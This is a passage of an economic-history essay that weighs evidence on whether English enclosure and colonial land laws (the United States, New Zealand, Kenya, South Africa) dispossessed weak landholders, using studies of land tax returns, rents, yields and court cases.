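These historians disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Thompson accepted that the enclosers kept to the rules. Tate praised the commissioners, who started work only after Parliament had settled the terms. The commissioners at Burton Latimer listened to Daniels and other old residents, but by then the committee had refused to improve the terms for the poor. Even an honest commissioner had to apply an act that compensated legal rights and might compensate nothing else. In Baker and Conning's notation, τ could be 1 for the owner of a common-right cottage and close to 0 for a neighbouring family with no legal right.

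Tenants could lose out even where the commissioners recognised the right in full, because the compensation went to the owner of the cottage. At Burton Latimer only four cottages were owner-occupied, and the promoters relied on a clergyman who owned three cottages to persuade the other owners to ignore their tenants' claims. Tan cites the agricultural writer Arthur Young, who found that cottagers at Baldon in Oxfordshire still had their two to four acres after enclosure but no longer kept cows on them.

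"Robbery" is therefore a poor description of how most commissioners behaved. But the householders of Burton Latimer were still dispossessed, which can happen without anyone breaking the law.

The poor may also have done worse in later enclosures. Humphries cites the historian J. M. Martin, who detected "a distinct decline in generosity over time" in commissioners' compensation to them. The dispossession claim would predict this if land was gaining value over the same years, but Martin's observation does not show that land values caused the decline.

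### How many labourers had a right to lose

Many accounts of enclosure assume that most labourers had common rights beforehand. Shaw-Taylor tested this in *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001), a study of ten settlements in the south and east Midlands. For places in this region, he listed the owners of common-field land and of cottages with common rights, identified their tenants, and traced the occupations of owners and tenants.

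At Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire in 1798, labourers made up 64 percent of the men. The village had 53 dwellings with common rights, each of which allowed two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Labourers owned only one or two of these dwellings and rented perhaps seven to ten, so more than 80 percent of labouring households had no access to one. Farmers held 69 percent of the tenancies, and some had as many as five. One labourer owned a quarter of an acre, but without grazing rights on the common. The other settlements gave similar results. Shaw-Taylor concludes that about 85 percent of agricultural labourers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century, and that most labourers therefore lost nothing when the commons disappeared.

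This is strong evidence against the idea that every villager kept a cow by right, but weaker evidence about people who used the land without a right that the records recognised. A historian who counted only the common-right cottages at Burton Latimer would miss the householders who grazed cows on the wold simply because they lived in the village.

Shaw-Taylor's method probably misses more people in villages that policed their commons loosely. Tan describes manor courts that fined people 3 to 15 shillings for overstocking, and villages that required parish brands on animals so that an intruder's cow would stand out. Where grazing was scarce and the jury was strict, few labourers could have kept a cow without a recorded right, so Shaw-Taylor's count is probably close to the truth. The wold at Burton Latimer had no stint limiting the number of animals, so an extra cow caused less trouble. Humphries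 also cites the geographer June Sheppard, who found that all established households in the Yorkshire townships she surveyed had access to the wastes.

The commons provided more than grazing for cows. According to *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, Neeson's thesis, landless villagers gathered firewood, furze and much else in royal forests, fens and parishes with large wastes. Women and children did most of this work, and a list of cottage tenants and their occupations would reveal little of it. Humphries argues that historians who dismissed common rights as unimportant to working people overlooked the value of this work, which she estimated from the prices of the same or similar goods. She cites evidence that a family that worked hard could glean enough grain to supply its bread through the winter. Without these resources, the whole family depended more on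 wages, and women had fewer ways to contribute to its income.

Some access to the land survived enclosure. Under the common law, entering a field in pursuit of vermin was not trespass. McDonagh and Daniels found that Northamptonshire parishes went on paying bounties for sparrows, moles and hedgehogs long after enclosure, and that labourers and cottagers' children were among those paid. This income was small, a few pence for a mole, and hardly made up for the loss of a cow.

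Shaw-Taylor's evidence also comes from the end of the eighteenth century. He accepts that more labourers may have held rights earlier but says there is no positive evidence of it. Elsewhere, many villagers had lost their land long before then. Official inquiries in 1607 found that landowners in Northamptonshire had enclosed more than 27,000 acres and evicted almost 1,500 people since 1578. Studies of parliamentary enclosure begin well after these losses, so they cannot measure the weakest villagers' total losses from enclosure.

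If Shaw-Taylor is right that few labourers kept cows on the commons, many of the people with most to lose from parliamentary enclosure ranked a little above the labourers. They were small farmers and the minority of craftsmen and traders who had common rights, and they do appear in the tax returns.

### Who left the land

Neeson used land tax returns to follow landholders in Northamptonshire, where about two-thirds of parishes had an enclosure act in the century after 1730. In many enclosing parishes, two-thirds of commoners sold some or all of their land or left the holdings they rented. In neighbouring open parishes, only half as many left their land over the same period. Small owners sold more often than anyone else. *Neeson's commoners* (History of Public Space, 2019) summarises the main conclusion of her later book, which is that turnover was heavy at enclosure, the original holdings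 shrank sharply, and the number of small owners and tenants fell.

People bought and sold land and moved away in every village, so losses after enclosure need to be compared with those in open parishes. When Burton Latimer was enclosed, it had 22 owner-occupiers, and at least two-thirds of them had signed the petition against enclosure. Five years after the award, seven of the 22 no longer owned or rented any land, six owned less than before, and nine had kept or enlarged their holdings. Almost half of the small tenants had also stopped renting land. Neeson's comparison with neighbouring open parishes suggests that about half of such departures and sales would have happened without enclosure.

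Estimates of the loss differ partly because they measure different things. McDonagh and Daniels cite Neeson's estimate that enclosure dispossessed 49 percent of the county's landholders, whereas the number of small owners in enclosed parishes fell by only 21 percent. If one family sells its plot and a new family buys it, the number of owners stays the same. Humphries cites Turner's study of several Buckinghamshire villages, where tradespeople, professionals and small investors from the towns replaced many independent smallholders. The distribution of holdings by size barely changed, even where most of the owners were new. Historians who concluded from a stable number of small holdings that small farmers survived enclosure may therefore have been counting the people who replaced them.

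The tax returns give little evidence of why a family sold. They do not distinguish an owner who could not pay for his fences from one who took a high price for his improved land and opened a shop. They also record sums of tax, which historians have to convert into acres. This conversion can go wrong at enclosure, when a plot of land might replace a tithe and a common might become taxable for the first time. Neeson's results make it likely that enclosure pushed many small holders out, but they do not show how many of those who sold were worse off.

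Many people resisted enclosure. McDonagh and Daniels report from Neeson's work that opponents petitioned against 18 Northamptonshire enclosures, and that for a third of successful bills, more than a tenth of local landholders refused to sign. Promoters dropped 22 percent of bills before any formal challenge in Parliament, possibly because of local opposition. At Corby, Aynho and Ringstead, decades passed between the first attempt and the final enclosure. After a petition from West Haddon failed in 1764, a newspaper notice invited people to a football match in the open fields, where the crowd pulled up and burned fencing said to be worth £1,500. Such resistance made enclosure more expensive, but villagers gained from it only if the promoters gave way or offered better terms.

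Turner found that enclosure tended to come later where many small proprietors shared the land. The parishes that were still open may therefore have had more small owners, or better organised ones, so some of the difference in turnover between open and enclosed parishes could reflect the strength of those owners rather than the effect of enclosure.

Neeson's neighbouring parishes presumably faced similar grain prices in any given year. This makes it easier to attribute the difference between them to enclosure, but it also means the comparison cannot show whether high prices led landowners to enclose. To test that, historians need to compare years or places where the gains from enclosure differed.

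## English enclosure in statistics: prices, rents, yields and inequality

If rising land values led landowners to enclose, they should have enclosed most when and where the new use of the land had become more profitable. National wool and wheat prices can help test this, because no single village could influence them.

### Wool and sheep before 1600

*The Enclosures in England*, by Bradley, reports that wool prices fell in the fifteenth century and lagged behind wheat prices in the sixteenth. Price changes alone therefore gave landlords less and less reason to turn cornfields into pasture, contrary to the traditional explanation that they replaced ploughmen with sheep because wool had become so valuable. Bradley thought that long cropping had exhausted the soil of the common fields. In the models' notation, this means the customary rent r<sub>c</sub> had fallen, which can make enclosure profitable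 without any rise in the enclosed rent r<sub>e</sub>. Labour costs also mattered. One shepherd can look after land that would need several ploughmen, so high wages favour sheep even when wool is cheap.

Historians cannot date early enclosure well enough to test any of these explanations closely. Turner (1986), in *Parliamentary Enclosures*, reports J. R. Wordie's estimate that 45 percent of England was already enclosed by 1500. Wordie estimated that landowners enclosed only 2 percent in the sixteenth century, when they were supposedly evicting villagers to make room for sheep, and 24 percent in the seventeenth. But the seventeenth-century figure is a residual. Wordie could not date about a quarter of the country's enclosure, and he assigned it to that century, which has the poorest records.

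Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, treated land owned by charities as a sample of all land. They found that 27 percent of England was common land in 1600. Wordie's figures imply that 53 percent was still unenclosed in 1600 and 29 percent in 1700. If Clark and Clark are right, most of the seventeenth-century enclosure in Wordie's estimate happened earlier or never happened.

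### The two waves of acts

Parliamentary enclosure is much easier to date. By Turner's figures, acts of Parliament enclosed 18 percent of England in two bursts, one in the 1760s and 1770s and the other during the wars with France between 1793 and 1815.

Grain was cheap in the second quarter of the eighteenth century, while demand for meat and dairy products was growing. Farmers on the heavy soils of the Midlands began to move from crops to grass, and continued after grain prices recovered in the 1750s. Parker (1960), in *Enclosures In The Eighteenth Century*, also points to rising corn and livestock prices in the 1760s as a reason to enclose. By the late 1790s the price of corn was climbing steeply. Landowners then enclosed lighter soils to grow more grain, and ploughed hillsides and wastes in counties such as Cumberland.

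This change in the kind of land enclosed is better evidence that prices influenced enclosure than the dates alone. Owners of heavy land enclosed first, when pasture paid well, and owners of light land and waste followed when grain did. If enclosure bills had simply become easier to pass, acts should have increased on all soils at once. Enclosure itself probably did not cause the high wartime prices, since a larger harvest would have lowered them.

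Other causes are harder to separate from prices. Turner reports a strong relationship between enclosure and the ease of borrowing. Interest rates were low for most of the century outside wartime. They reached unprecedented levels during the French wars, but inflation kept the real cost of borrowing low. Inflation also raised wheat prices, so the second wave of enclosure could reflect high grain prices, cheap credit or both. Population growth also raised the demand for food, and Turner considers it unclear whether that growth prompted changes in farming or followed from them.

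The law changed at about the same time as prices. Before landowners began to use acts of Parliament regularly, around 1750, they could enclose a whole parish only if every owner agreed. An act let them overrule the objectors. In the models' terms, τ fell for small owners just as the gains from enclosure were rising. Still, Heldring and colleagues cite a study of four southern counties where landowners enclosed by private agreement as often as by act in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

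Clark (1998), in *Commons Sense*, attributes enclosure mainly to changing relative prices. He argues that it was generally unprofitable before 1750, when price changes made private property slightly more efficient, and that owners then responded quickly to modest profits. If enclosure had been as profitable as its promoters claimed, landowners would have passed up about 15 percent of their potential income for generations. Clark's account explains why the open fields lasted so long without supposing that landowners were foolish or restrained by custom. It does not separate the effect of prices from that of the new enclosure procedure, which became common in the same years.

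Prices also do not explain why one village enclosed decades before another. North Buckinghamshire and Oxfordshire sold into much the same markets, but Buckinghamshire enclosed decades earlier. Turner argues that this was because Oxfordshire farmers had adapted their open fields to new crops, while village rules in Buckinghamshire hindered attempts to grow more grass. Prices therefore seem to have influenced when landowners enclosed and on what soils, but local farming and the number of owners who had to agree affected which villages enclosed first.

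### Estimating the effects

Heldring and colleagues find that by 1836, parishes enclosed by act grew only about 3 percent more wheat per acre than other parishes, after allowing for soil, location and similar differences. Land ownership was also more unequal in the enclosed parishes. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns land of equal value and approaches 1 when one person among many owns it all, was about 0.04 higher.

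This simple comparison probably understates the effects, because many parishes without an act had already enclosed much of their land. Elmstone Hardwicke, in Gloucestershire, had no act by 1838 and so counts as unenclosed, but one of its main farms was already 72 percent enclosed. Villages like this already had many of the gains from enclosure, which was one reason not to pay for an act.

To get round the problem, Heldring and colleagues used an instrument, which is something that makes an event more likely in some places than in others but has no other connection with the outcome under study. In a lottery for school places, for example, winners are more likely to attend the school, and since chance picked them, any later difference between winners and losers must come from the school.

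Heldring and colleagues used the committees of local MPs that examined enclosure bills as a substitute for a lottery, since some committees applied the rules more strictly than others. About 20 percent of bills failed. For each parish, they calculated the share of petitions from the 350 nearest parishes that succeeded, leaving out the parish's own. Meldreth, in Cambridgeshire, has neighbours in this group from as far as Hertfordshire and Bedfordshire. When Meldreth petitioned in 1812, its committee included MPs for both Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire. The calculation also estimates how strict a committee would have been with a parish that never petitioned.

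The estimates cover 3,641 parishes, 1,163 of them enclosed by act. Where the success rate of petitions was 10 percentage points higher, a parish was about 5.8 percentage points more likely to have an act, and its wheat yield was about 2.6 percent higher. If the extra acts explain the whole difference in yields, each act raised yields by about 45 percent (2.6 divided by 0.058). The same method, with a slightly larger sample, gives a rise of 0.22 in the Gini coefficient, which averaged 0.74 across all parishes.

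The effects are large, but their margins of error are wide. The 95 percent confidence interval for wheat runs from an increase of about 8 percent to more than a doubling, and the interval for the Gini runs from about 2 points to 42. Heldring and colleagues also got the 45 percent figure by reading a difference in natural logarithms as a percentage, and an exact conversion would give 57 percent.

The estimates apply to parishes whose decision to enclose depended on how easily a bill would pass. Many other parishes would never have sought an act, usually because they had little left to gain. Heldring and colleagues estimate a much smaller average effect when they include those parishes too. They describe this average effect in two slightly different ways, which together imply the ranges in the last row below.

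| Estimate | Wheat yield | Gini of land values |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +3 percent | +4 points |
| Parishes whose decision depended on the chance of success | +45 percent | +22 points |
| Average over all parishes | about +11 to +14 percent | about +5 to +8 points |

The average is a better guide to a typical village. Parishes enclosed by act grew about 22 bushels of wheat an acre in 1836. If their acts had raised yields by 45 percent, they would have grown about 15 bushels without enclosure. The open farms in Allen's records already averaged 24.5 bushels in the late 1760s. Some backward villages may well have grown only 15, but it is hard to believe that most did.

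### Is the instrument sound?

The method works only if the success of nearby petitions had no link to a parish's harvests or landownership except through enclosure. Heldring and colleagues checked several parish characteristics from before the acts, including tax payments and population in 1525, the soil's suitability for wheat, and the number of MPs and nobles living there in 1700. None had a clear relationship with the success of nearby petitions.

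None of these checks measures how many people shared the land just before enclosure, the factor that matters most for the inequality result. In a district full of small owners, more petitions might fail because of local opposition, and the land would be more equally divided whatever Parliament did. Some of the 22 points could therefore come from differences that existed before any act.

Heldring and colleagues also removed the nearest parishes from each group of 350, in case neighbours resembled one another. The effect on wheat barely changed until they had removed about 100, and then it fell to zero. The more distant parishes may have had different MPs and no longer indicated how strict a committee would be, or the original result may have depended on similarities between neighbours.

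The yield data have gaps because they come from surveys that officials made after 1836 to replace tithes with money payments. Many enclosure acts had already abolished the tithe, so the surveys covered the Midlands thinly, where parliamentary enclosure was most intense. Where an act had abolished only part of the tithe, the surveyors often recorded yields on land that the act had not touched. The effect remains when Heldring and colleagues exclude the Midlands, or exclude parishes whose acts had abolished tithes, so these gaps are less likely to have produced it.

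The study has circulated in draft since 2021, and the figures here come from the version of May 2024.

### What higher rents prove

Heldring and colleagues also used a second method that does not depend on MPs. It uses rents that Gregory Clark had collected from official inquiries into charities, which owned about 2 percent of England's farmland. Because some plots appear several times, they could compare a plot's rent before and after enclosure with rents on plots that no act enclosed. Before enclosure, rents in the two groups moved together. In the decade of enclosure, rent on the enclosed plots rose by about 5 shillings an acre relative to the others, or 25 percent of the average rent of about £1.

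This is far below the doubling or trebling that landowners expected. If enclosure cost £12 an acre, an extra 5 shillings was a return of only 2 percent a year, less than the interest on a loan. But Turner gives £12 as a high figure that includes fencing, and says earlier historians put the cost at £2 to £3. At £3 the return would be about 8 percent. At either cost, the charity rents fit the modest profits Clark reports better than they fit the promoters' promises.

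Economists have used rents to estimate how much enclosure raised productivity. Suppose a farm sells £100 of produce a year and spends £30 on rent and £70 on labour, animals and equipment. After enclosure the rent doubles to £60 and the other costs stay the same. If the farmer still breaks even, he must be producing £130 from the same resources, so productivity has risen by 30 percent. In general, the estimated percentage rise in productivity is the percentage rise in rent multiplied by land's share of total costs.

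In *The Enclosure of Open Fields* (1972), McCloskey calculated a gain of 7 percent this way. In 1989, McCloskey raised the estimate to 30 percent, relying on contemporary reports that rents doubled, but acknowledged that it could be as low as 6.5 percent. The charity rents imply a gain of 7.5 percent.

The rule fails if the old rent was too low. Suppose the tenant had been keeping £30 of profit that would have gone to his landlord in a competitive market. The landlord could then double the rent without the farm producing anything more. Allen found evidence of this in Arthur Young's records of 231 farms. After paying for everything except land, an open farm had £2.16 an acre left. Rent took £0.73 and taxes and tithes £0.21, so the tenant kept £1.22, compared with £0.24 on enclosed farms.

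Open farms looked more profitable partly because their tenants also used commons, which did not count towards their acreage. Allen found no significant difference in efficiency between open and enclosed farms once he allowed for common rights, rainfall and temperature. He concluded that enclosure mainly transferred income from tenants to landowners. Nearly every enclosure act cancelled existing leases, which let landlords set new rents.

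The tenants in Allen's records were farmers rather than cottagers. Their open farms averaged 247 acres, and they employed labourers. Losing a cheap lease could cost such a farmer a large part of his income, but he had other ways to make a living.

Allen's calculations also suggest that farmers paid about 6 shillings more rent for an acre that carried the right to graze one sheep on the common, close to the 5.8 shillings a year that such a sheep typically earned. Nobody would have paid for access if overgrazing had ruined the commons. The customary rent that an encloser took was therefore real income to somebody, even where enclosure later raised output.

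Allen's sample had only 27 fully open farms. It had no farms on the heaviest clays and too few purely grassland farms to include. His results are therefore little help in understanding the conversion of heavy land to pasture, which was a large part of the first wave of enclosure acts. Enclosed farms in his sample also had slightly lower wheat yields than open ones, which made Turner doubt Young's data. Turner reports higher grain yields on enclosed farms in Northamptonshire around 1801, high enough to grow more grain on less land and free the rest for grass.

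Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A farmer can get more wheat from an acre by using more labour and manure, which raises the yield without necessarily raising productivity. Some gains also came from the new roads and compact farms rather than from the right to exclude others. An average yield increase of about 10 percent is compatible with a productivity gain of 7 or 8 percent, and landlords could still have gained at their tenants' expense if both figures are right. The evidence gives less support to the view that enclosure transformed farming everywhere, or that it only redistributed money.

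### What the land Gini leaves out

Of these statistics, the rise in the Gini comes closest to measuring dispossession. Heldring and colleagues calculated it from the value of more than 8 million plots. They counted everyone who owned or farmed a plot, and gave a value of zero to tenants who owned nothing. They left out people who neither owned nor rented a plot.

The Gini can miss the families who lost most, because those who sell their land and leave the parish drop out of the records. In a parish where a squire owns land worth £70 and three smallholders own £10 each, the Gini is 0.45. If one smallholder sells to the squire and stays on as his tenant, it rises to 0.60. If he sells and leaves, it rises only to 0.47. If all three sell and leave, the squire is the only landowner recorded and the Gini falls to zero. Heldring and colleagues' results were similar when they allowed for the number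 of landowners, so such departures probably don't explain their finding.

The Gini can also rise when nobody has lost land. A cottager who receives an acre for his common right becomes a very small landowner. If he joins the original parish with land worth £1, the Gini rises from 0.45 to 0.55, although nobody else owns less. His acre might still be worth less to him than the grazing he gave up, but the Gini cannot show this because it does not count use rights.

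Tithes had a larger effect, because tithe owners gave up a claim on the harvest, which did not count as land, and received land in return. Heldring and colleagues cite estimates that tithe owners received 17 percent of the land that enclosure commissioners redistributed in Warwickshire and 20 percent in Buckinghamshire. At West Haddon, Thomas Whitfield owned 262 acres and the tithe before enclosure, and 600 acres after it. His neighbours lost land but no longer owed him part of their crops. Turner thought that tithe owners usually received more than the tithe was worth, so the neighbours probably got a poor bargain. Even so, the increase in Whitfield's acreage greatly overstates their loss.

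Land sales give more direct evidence about small owners. In Buckinghamshire, according to Turner, 30 to 50 percent of landowners sold up within two or three years of enclosure, while normal turnover was less than 20 percent in a decade. At Croston, in Lancashire, two large landowners received almost 600 of the common's 800 acres, and the number of farmers owning less than 5 acres fell from 68 to 40. The statistics and the local records both show that land became more concentrated. In a draft of January 2021, Heldring and colleagues reported a stronger effect on inequality where enclosure had mainly involved commons, which would fit a loss of shared grazing.

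By Clark and Clark's estimates, the poorest villagers had little land to lose in this period. Most common land in 1600 was open only to people with formal rights. The waste that landless people could use made up about 4 percent of England, and most of it was poor land. Losing it could still be serious for a family that depended on it for fuel or a cow's grazing. At Burton Latimer, householders who neither owned nor rented land could lose all their grazing without changing the parish's Gini coefficient.

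## Colonial land loss in laws and case histories

Colonial governments acquired indigenous land under laws they made themselves, much as English landowners enclosed commons through a Parliament they controlled. Four legal devices enabled much of this acquisition in the United States and the British colonies, and each lowered the price a taker had to pay. Governments made themselves the only permitted buyer, declared unfarmed land empty, converted a group's land into shares that individuals could sell, and confined people to reserves.

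### One permitted buyer

In 1773 and 1775, two companies of speculators bought land in the Illinois and Wabash country from the Illinois and Piankashaw nations. Between 1803 and 1809 the same nations sold it again, to the United States, and William McIntosh later bought land from the government. Heirs to the companies' claims sued him, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1823. In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, Chief Justice Marshall held that Native nations were the rightful occupants of their land and could go on using it as they pleased. But they could sell it only to the government whose predecessors had "discovered" it, so American courts would not recognise the companies' title.

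The legal scholar Eric Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), argues that the rule served to keep land cheap. His example has two buyers and two tracts, treated here as one acre each. The buyers can resell the land to settlers for $3 an acre. If they don't bid against each other, they pay 2 cents an acre, and if they do, they pay $1. A buyer who bids high while the other bids low gets both tracts. Their profits, in cents, are as follows:

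| | Buyer B bids low | Buyer B bids high |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer A bids low** | A 298, B 298 | A 0, B 400 |
| **Buyer A bids high** | A 400, B 0 | A 200, B 200 |

A and B each earn more by bidding high, whatever the other does, so both bid high and the sellers receive $2 for the two acres. If the law recognises only one buyer, the sellers receive 4 cents.

The prices in the example come from the historical record. According to Kades, the United States usually paid less than 2 cents an acre for land east of the Mississippi and charged settlers about $2. Administrative costs account for little of the difference. In Indiana, the government spent about $90,000 on surveys, salaries and land boards before the War of 1812, roughly what one land office took in during its first five months of sales.

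Governments gave other reasons for the rule. New York's constitution of 1777 banned private purchases because frauds against Native sellers had caused dangerous discontent, and a merchant who cheated a nation could be in Philadelphia, far from any reprisals. Kades accepts that this was a real problem, but replies that the government could have supervised private sales, or auctioned the land on the nations' behalf for a commission. Either would have dealt with fraud and still given the sellers a market price. This is a good argument about what the rule achieved, but weaker evidence of what the judges intended, since Marshall never mentions keeping prices down in his opinion.

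The gap between 2 cents and $2 had other causes. Settlers brought diseases that killed their Native neighbours, and they cleared forest and reduced the game. That made the next strip of land worth less to the people who hunted on it, and the government then bought that strip too. In Baker and Conning's terms, the customary rent fell along the frontier while the rent a settler could earn was rising, so the price would have dropped even with several buyers.

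Native leaders understood the consequences of having only one buyer for their land. In 1793 a group of nations told American commissioners that they had never given anyone the sole right to purchase it, and that "we consider ourselves free to make any bargain or cession of lands". But this freedom was of little use while Britain wasn't buying land and American courts ignored private deeds.

### Empty land, divided land and reserves

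A government that already owns land does not have to buy it. Under British law the Crown owned vacant land, and in Marshall's account of its power to grant American land, "no distinction was taken between vacant lands and lands occupied by the Indians". Virginia opened an office to sell land in Kentucky in 1779, when Native nations still held all of Kentucky.

According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, McIntosh's side went further, using John Locke's theory that people come to own land by working it to argue that nations which did not farm in the European way had nothing to sell. Marshall declined to rule on whether farmers had a right to expel hunters, and he left the nations a right of occupancy that the government could end only by purchase or conquest. In Australia, officials recognised no such right. When John Batman bought land around Port Phillip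 from Aboriginal leaders in 1835, the governor of New South Wales declared the purchase void because the land already belonged to the Crown. Australia's High Court did not accept that native title had survived British settlement until the Mabo decision of 1992.

Dividing a group's land into individual shares changes who has to agree to a sale. Suppose 100 people share a block worth £1,000 to them, or £10 each. As a group they would refuse anything under £1,000. If a court registers ten of them as the owners, each can sell a tenth of the block, worth £100, while personally giving up only the £10 he had under custom. A buyer who deals with them one at a time could get the whole block for little more than £100. Many of the ten would refuse out of loyalty or shame, but a man in debt to the buyer might have to sell anyway.

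Reserves are harder to classify, because many indigenous leaders wanted them. Fletcher, in *Systemic Racism and the Dispossession of Indigenous Wealth in the United States*, notes that most of the nearly 400 ratified treaties set aside homelands, and that Native negotiators usually insisted on holding them in common. A reserve could protect the land inside its boundary, but it also released the land outside. People who could no longer hunt or graze their animals there came to depend on the government for food, which made the next demand for land harder to refuse.

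Peoples who kept their land could still lose much of the income from it. Fletcher writes that the US government created Navajo and Hopi councils in the 1920s so that somebody could sign mineral leases, and that the two peoples received a small fraction of the minerals' value. In the 1980s the Navajo Nation negotiated a market rate for its coal, but the Interior Secretary delayed approval until the Nation accepted less. The Navajo later won $600 million in damages, but the Supreme Court overturned the award.

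### The Black Hills, 1868–1980

Case histories can establish the order of events, what the takers said they wanted and how they got it, but not how often land rose in value and nobody took it, because historians seldom write about cases where the holders kept their land. The four cases here are famous because the holders lost their land. They can still count against the dispossession claim if the holders lost the land before its value rose, or if the takers wanted something other than the land.

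The case of the Black Hills of South Dakota comes closest to a clean sequence in which land rises in value and its weak holders then lose it. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the history in a 1980 opinion. The Sioux had fought a war to keep settlers out, and in the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 the United States reserved the hills for them. It also agreed that no later cession would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it. A few years of relative peace followed.

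In July 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led about 1,000 soldiers and teamsters into the Black Hills to find a site for a fort and check old rumours of gold. He had confirmed the rumours by mid-August. For a while the army turned prospectors back. In 1875 a commission offered the Sioux $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent, but Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million. That November President Grant secretly decided that the army should stop resisting the miners.

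The government then ordered Sioux hunters to return to their agencies by 31 January 1876, which the winter made impossible, and treated those who stayed out as hostile. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June, but those who later surrendered lost their horses and weapons and depended on government rations. In August Congress refused to pay for more food until the Sioux gave up the hills. About 10 percent of the adult men signed. An act of February 1877 took well over 7 million acres from the Sioux and gave them about 900,000 acres elsewhere. In return, the government promised rations until the Sioux could support themselves.

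The Sioux held the land throughout, and the treaty that protected them was only six years old when gold was found. The government first offered to buy the land. When the two sides could not agree on a price, it withdrew its protection, disarmed the Sioux, and then made their food conditional on signing the land over. Some conflict was likely even without the gold, because the army already wanted a fort in the hills and many in Congress resented paying more than $1 million a year for rations. But neither of these explains the $6 million offer or the rush of miners.

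The courts took a century to put a value on the loss. In 1942 the Court of Claims dismissed the Sioux case as a moral claim that the Constitution's guarantee of compensation did not cover. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1980 and upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's estimated market value in 1877, plus 5 percent annual interest. Simple interest over 103 years comes to about $88 million. The principal was less than $2.50 an acre, nearly three times the offer of 1875 and a quarter of what the Sioux had asked. The Homestake mine alone went on to produce about 40 million ounces of gold.

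The Sioux nations have never taken the money, because they want the land. The government holds the money in trust and does not publish the balance. It is thought to exceed $1 billion, according to *Black Hills holy lands still not for sale* (Nauman, 2025).

### Māori land after 1865

New Zealand's colonial government first tried a monopoly on buying land, and later individual shares. According to the government website NZHistory, the Treaty of Waitangi (1840) gave the Crown the exclusive right to buy Māori land. The Crown used this right to buy most of the South Island. In 1848 it paid £2,000 for more than 13 million acres around what is now Canterbury, and within a few years a colonising company was selling farmland there to settlers at £3 an acre.

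Laws of 1862 and 1865 ended the monopoly and let settlers buy directly. By Kades's reasoning, competition among buyers should have enriched the sellers. They gained much less than the numbers in his example would suggest, because the government reorganised them at the same time. The 1865 act set up a Native Land Court to convert customary title into title that settlers could buy, and allowed at most ten names on a certificate. The court could award blocks of more than 5,000 acres to a tribe by name, but apparently never did, according to *Native Lands Act 1865* in Te Ara, the national encyclopedia.

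The ten may have been meant to act as trustees for the rest of the community. But once they had a Crown grant, they were the legal owners, according to Te Ara's *Te tango whenua*. The others had no say that a court would enforce. In Hawke's Bay, many chiefs exchanged their interests in the land for building materials, fencing wire, brandy and suits, and some fell into debt.

An 1891 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand shows that anyone who claimed an interest in a block could notify the court of it. Relatives who stayed away from the hearing risked the certificate going to others. Those who came had to pay for food and lodging in town, sometimes for months, because nobody knew when a case would be called. In 1883 the *New Zealand Herald* wrote that owners spent more on securing their land than it was worth, unless it was of considerable value (Te Ara, *Native Lands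 Acts 1862 and 1865*). The people who paid had not asked for a new title and did not need one under their own custom.

In its first twenty months the court ordered titles to 1,220,477 acres, more than three-quarters of them in Auckland Province, according to the National Library of New Zealand paper. By the middle of 1872 the total was about 5 million acres (over 2 million hectares). Parliament tried to correct the ten-owner rule in 1867 and abolished it in 1873, when it required the court to list every owner. This protected people whom the old certificates had left out, but it also let a buyer acquire dozens of separate shares one at a time. Māori held about four-fifths of the North Island in 1860 and roughly two-fifths by 1890.

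Banner argues in *Conquest by Contract* (2000) that the British had changed the rules of the land market in ways that moved wealth from sellers to buyers. Under the ten-owner certificate, for example, an honest settler could buy from the ten registered owners and still dispossess ninety others. Histories of these sales usually blame careless sellers or dishonest buyers, and Banner thinks both explanations miss the effect of the rules.

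The link with rising value is looser than in the Black Hills. The settler population more than quadrupled between 1858 and 1871, which raised demand for farmland, and nearly all the court's early titles were in the districts of Auckland, Wellington and Hawke's Bay, where many settlers wanted land. But the Crown had bought most of the South Island when land was cheap, so Māori also lost large areas before prices rose. The balance of force also changed during the wars of the 1860s, when thousands of British troops fought in the North Island and the government confiscated around 3 million acres, some of which it later returned. In the King Country, where Māori leaders could still keep surveyors out, the court made little headway until the 1880s. The region's land became more attractive to settlers during those years, but its people kept it while they had the power to refuse.

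### The Kenya Highlands and the Uganda Railway

In Kenya, land rose in value because of a railway built for other reasons. The British government built the line from Mombasa to Lake Victoria between 1896 and 1901, mainly to secure Uganda and the headwaters of the Nile. It ran through cool, fertile highlands that European farmers had previously had no practical way to reach or export from. The railway had cost more than £5 million and needed freight, so from 1902 Charles Eliot, who governed the territory, recruited settlers to supply it.

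The Crown Lands Ordinance of 1902 let officials sell or lease land that Africans were not actually occupying. Land they later left could go to settlers without their consent. In the late 1890s, famine, smallpox and cattle disease had killed many Kikuyu and Maasai and driven others away, so land that families had left for a few seasons looked empty. Where officials paid compensation, it was mostly for plots under crops, with little for fallow or pasture. Lord Delamere, the best-known settler, leased 100,000 acres for £200 a year.

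In 1904 Maasai leaders signed an agreement giving up their Rift Valley pastures for reserves "away from the railway line", which were to last as long as the Maasai existed as a people. Seven years later the government moved the northern group again, from Laikipia, to make room for more settlers. Some Maasai sued in 1913 and lost, because the courts treated the agreements as treaties between states, which a domestic court could not enforce. A 1915 ordinance classed even the African reserves as Crown land, and in 1921 the colony's Supreme Court held that Africans there were tenants at the will of the Crown. Settlers eventually held about 7 million acres.

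This sequence is good evidence that a jump in land value can lead to dispossession, because Britain had not chosen the railway's route for the farmland along it. But the railway also made it far cheaper to move officials and soldiers inland, so it reduced the cost of taking the highlands as well as raising the gain. The Kenyan history alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

### South Africa and the Natives Land Act

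By 1913 Africans in South Africa had lost most of their land in a long series of wars. Many had since returned to farming on white-owned land, paying rent in cash or giving the owner half the crop. Others pooled their money and bought farms. The discovery of diamonds in 1867 and of the Witwatersrand gold reef in 1886 created large new markets for food, and African farmers supplied them with some success.

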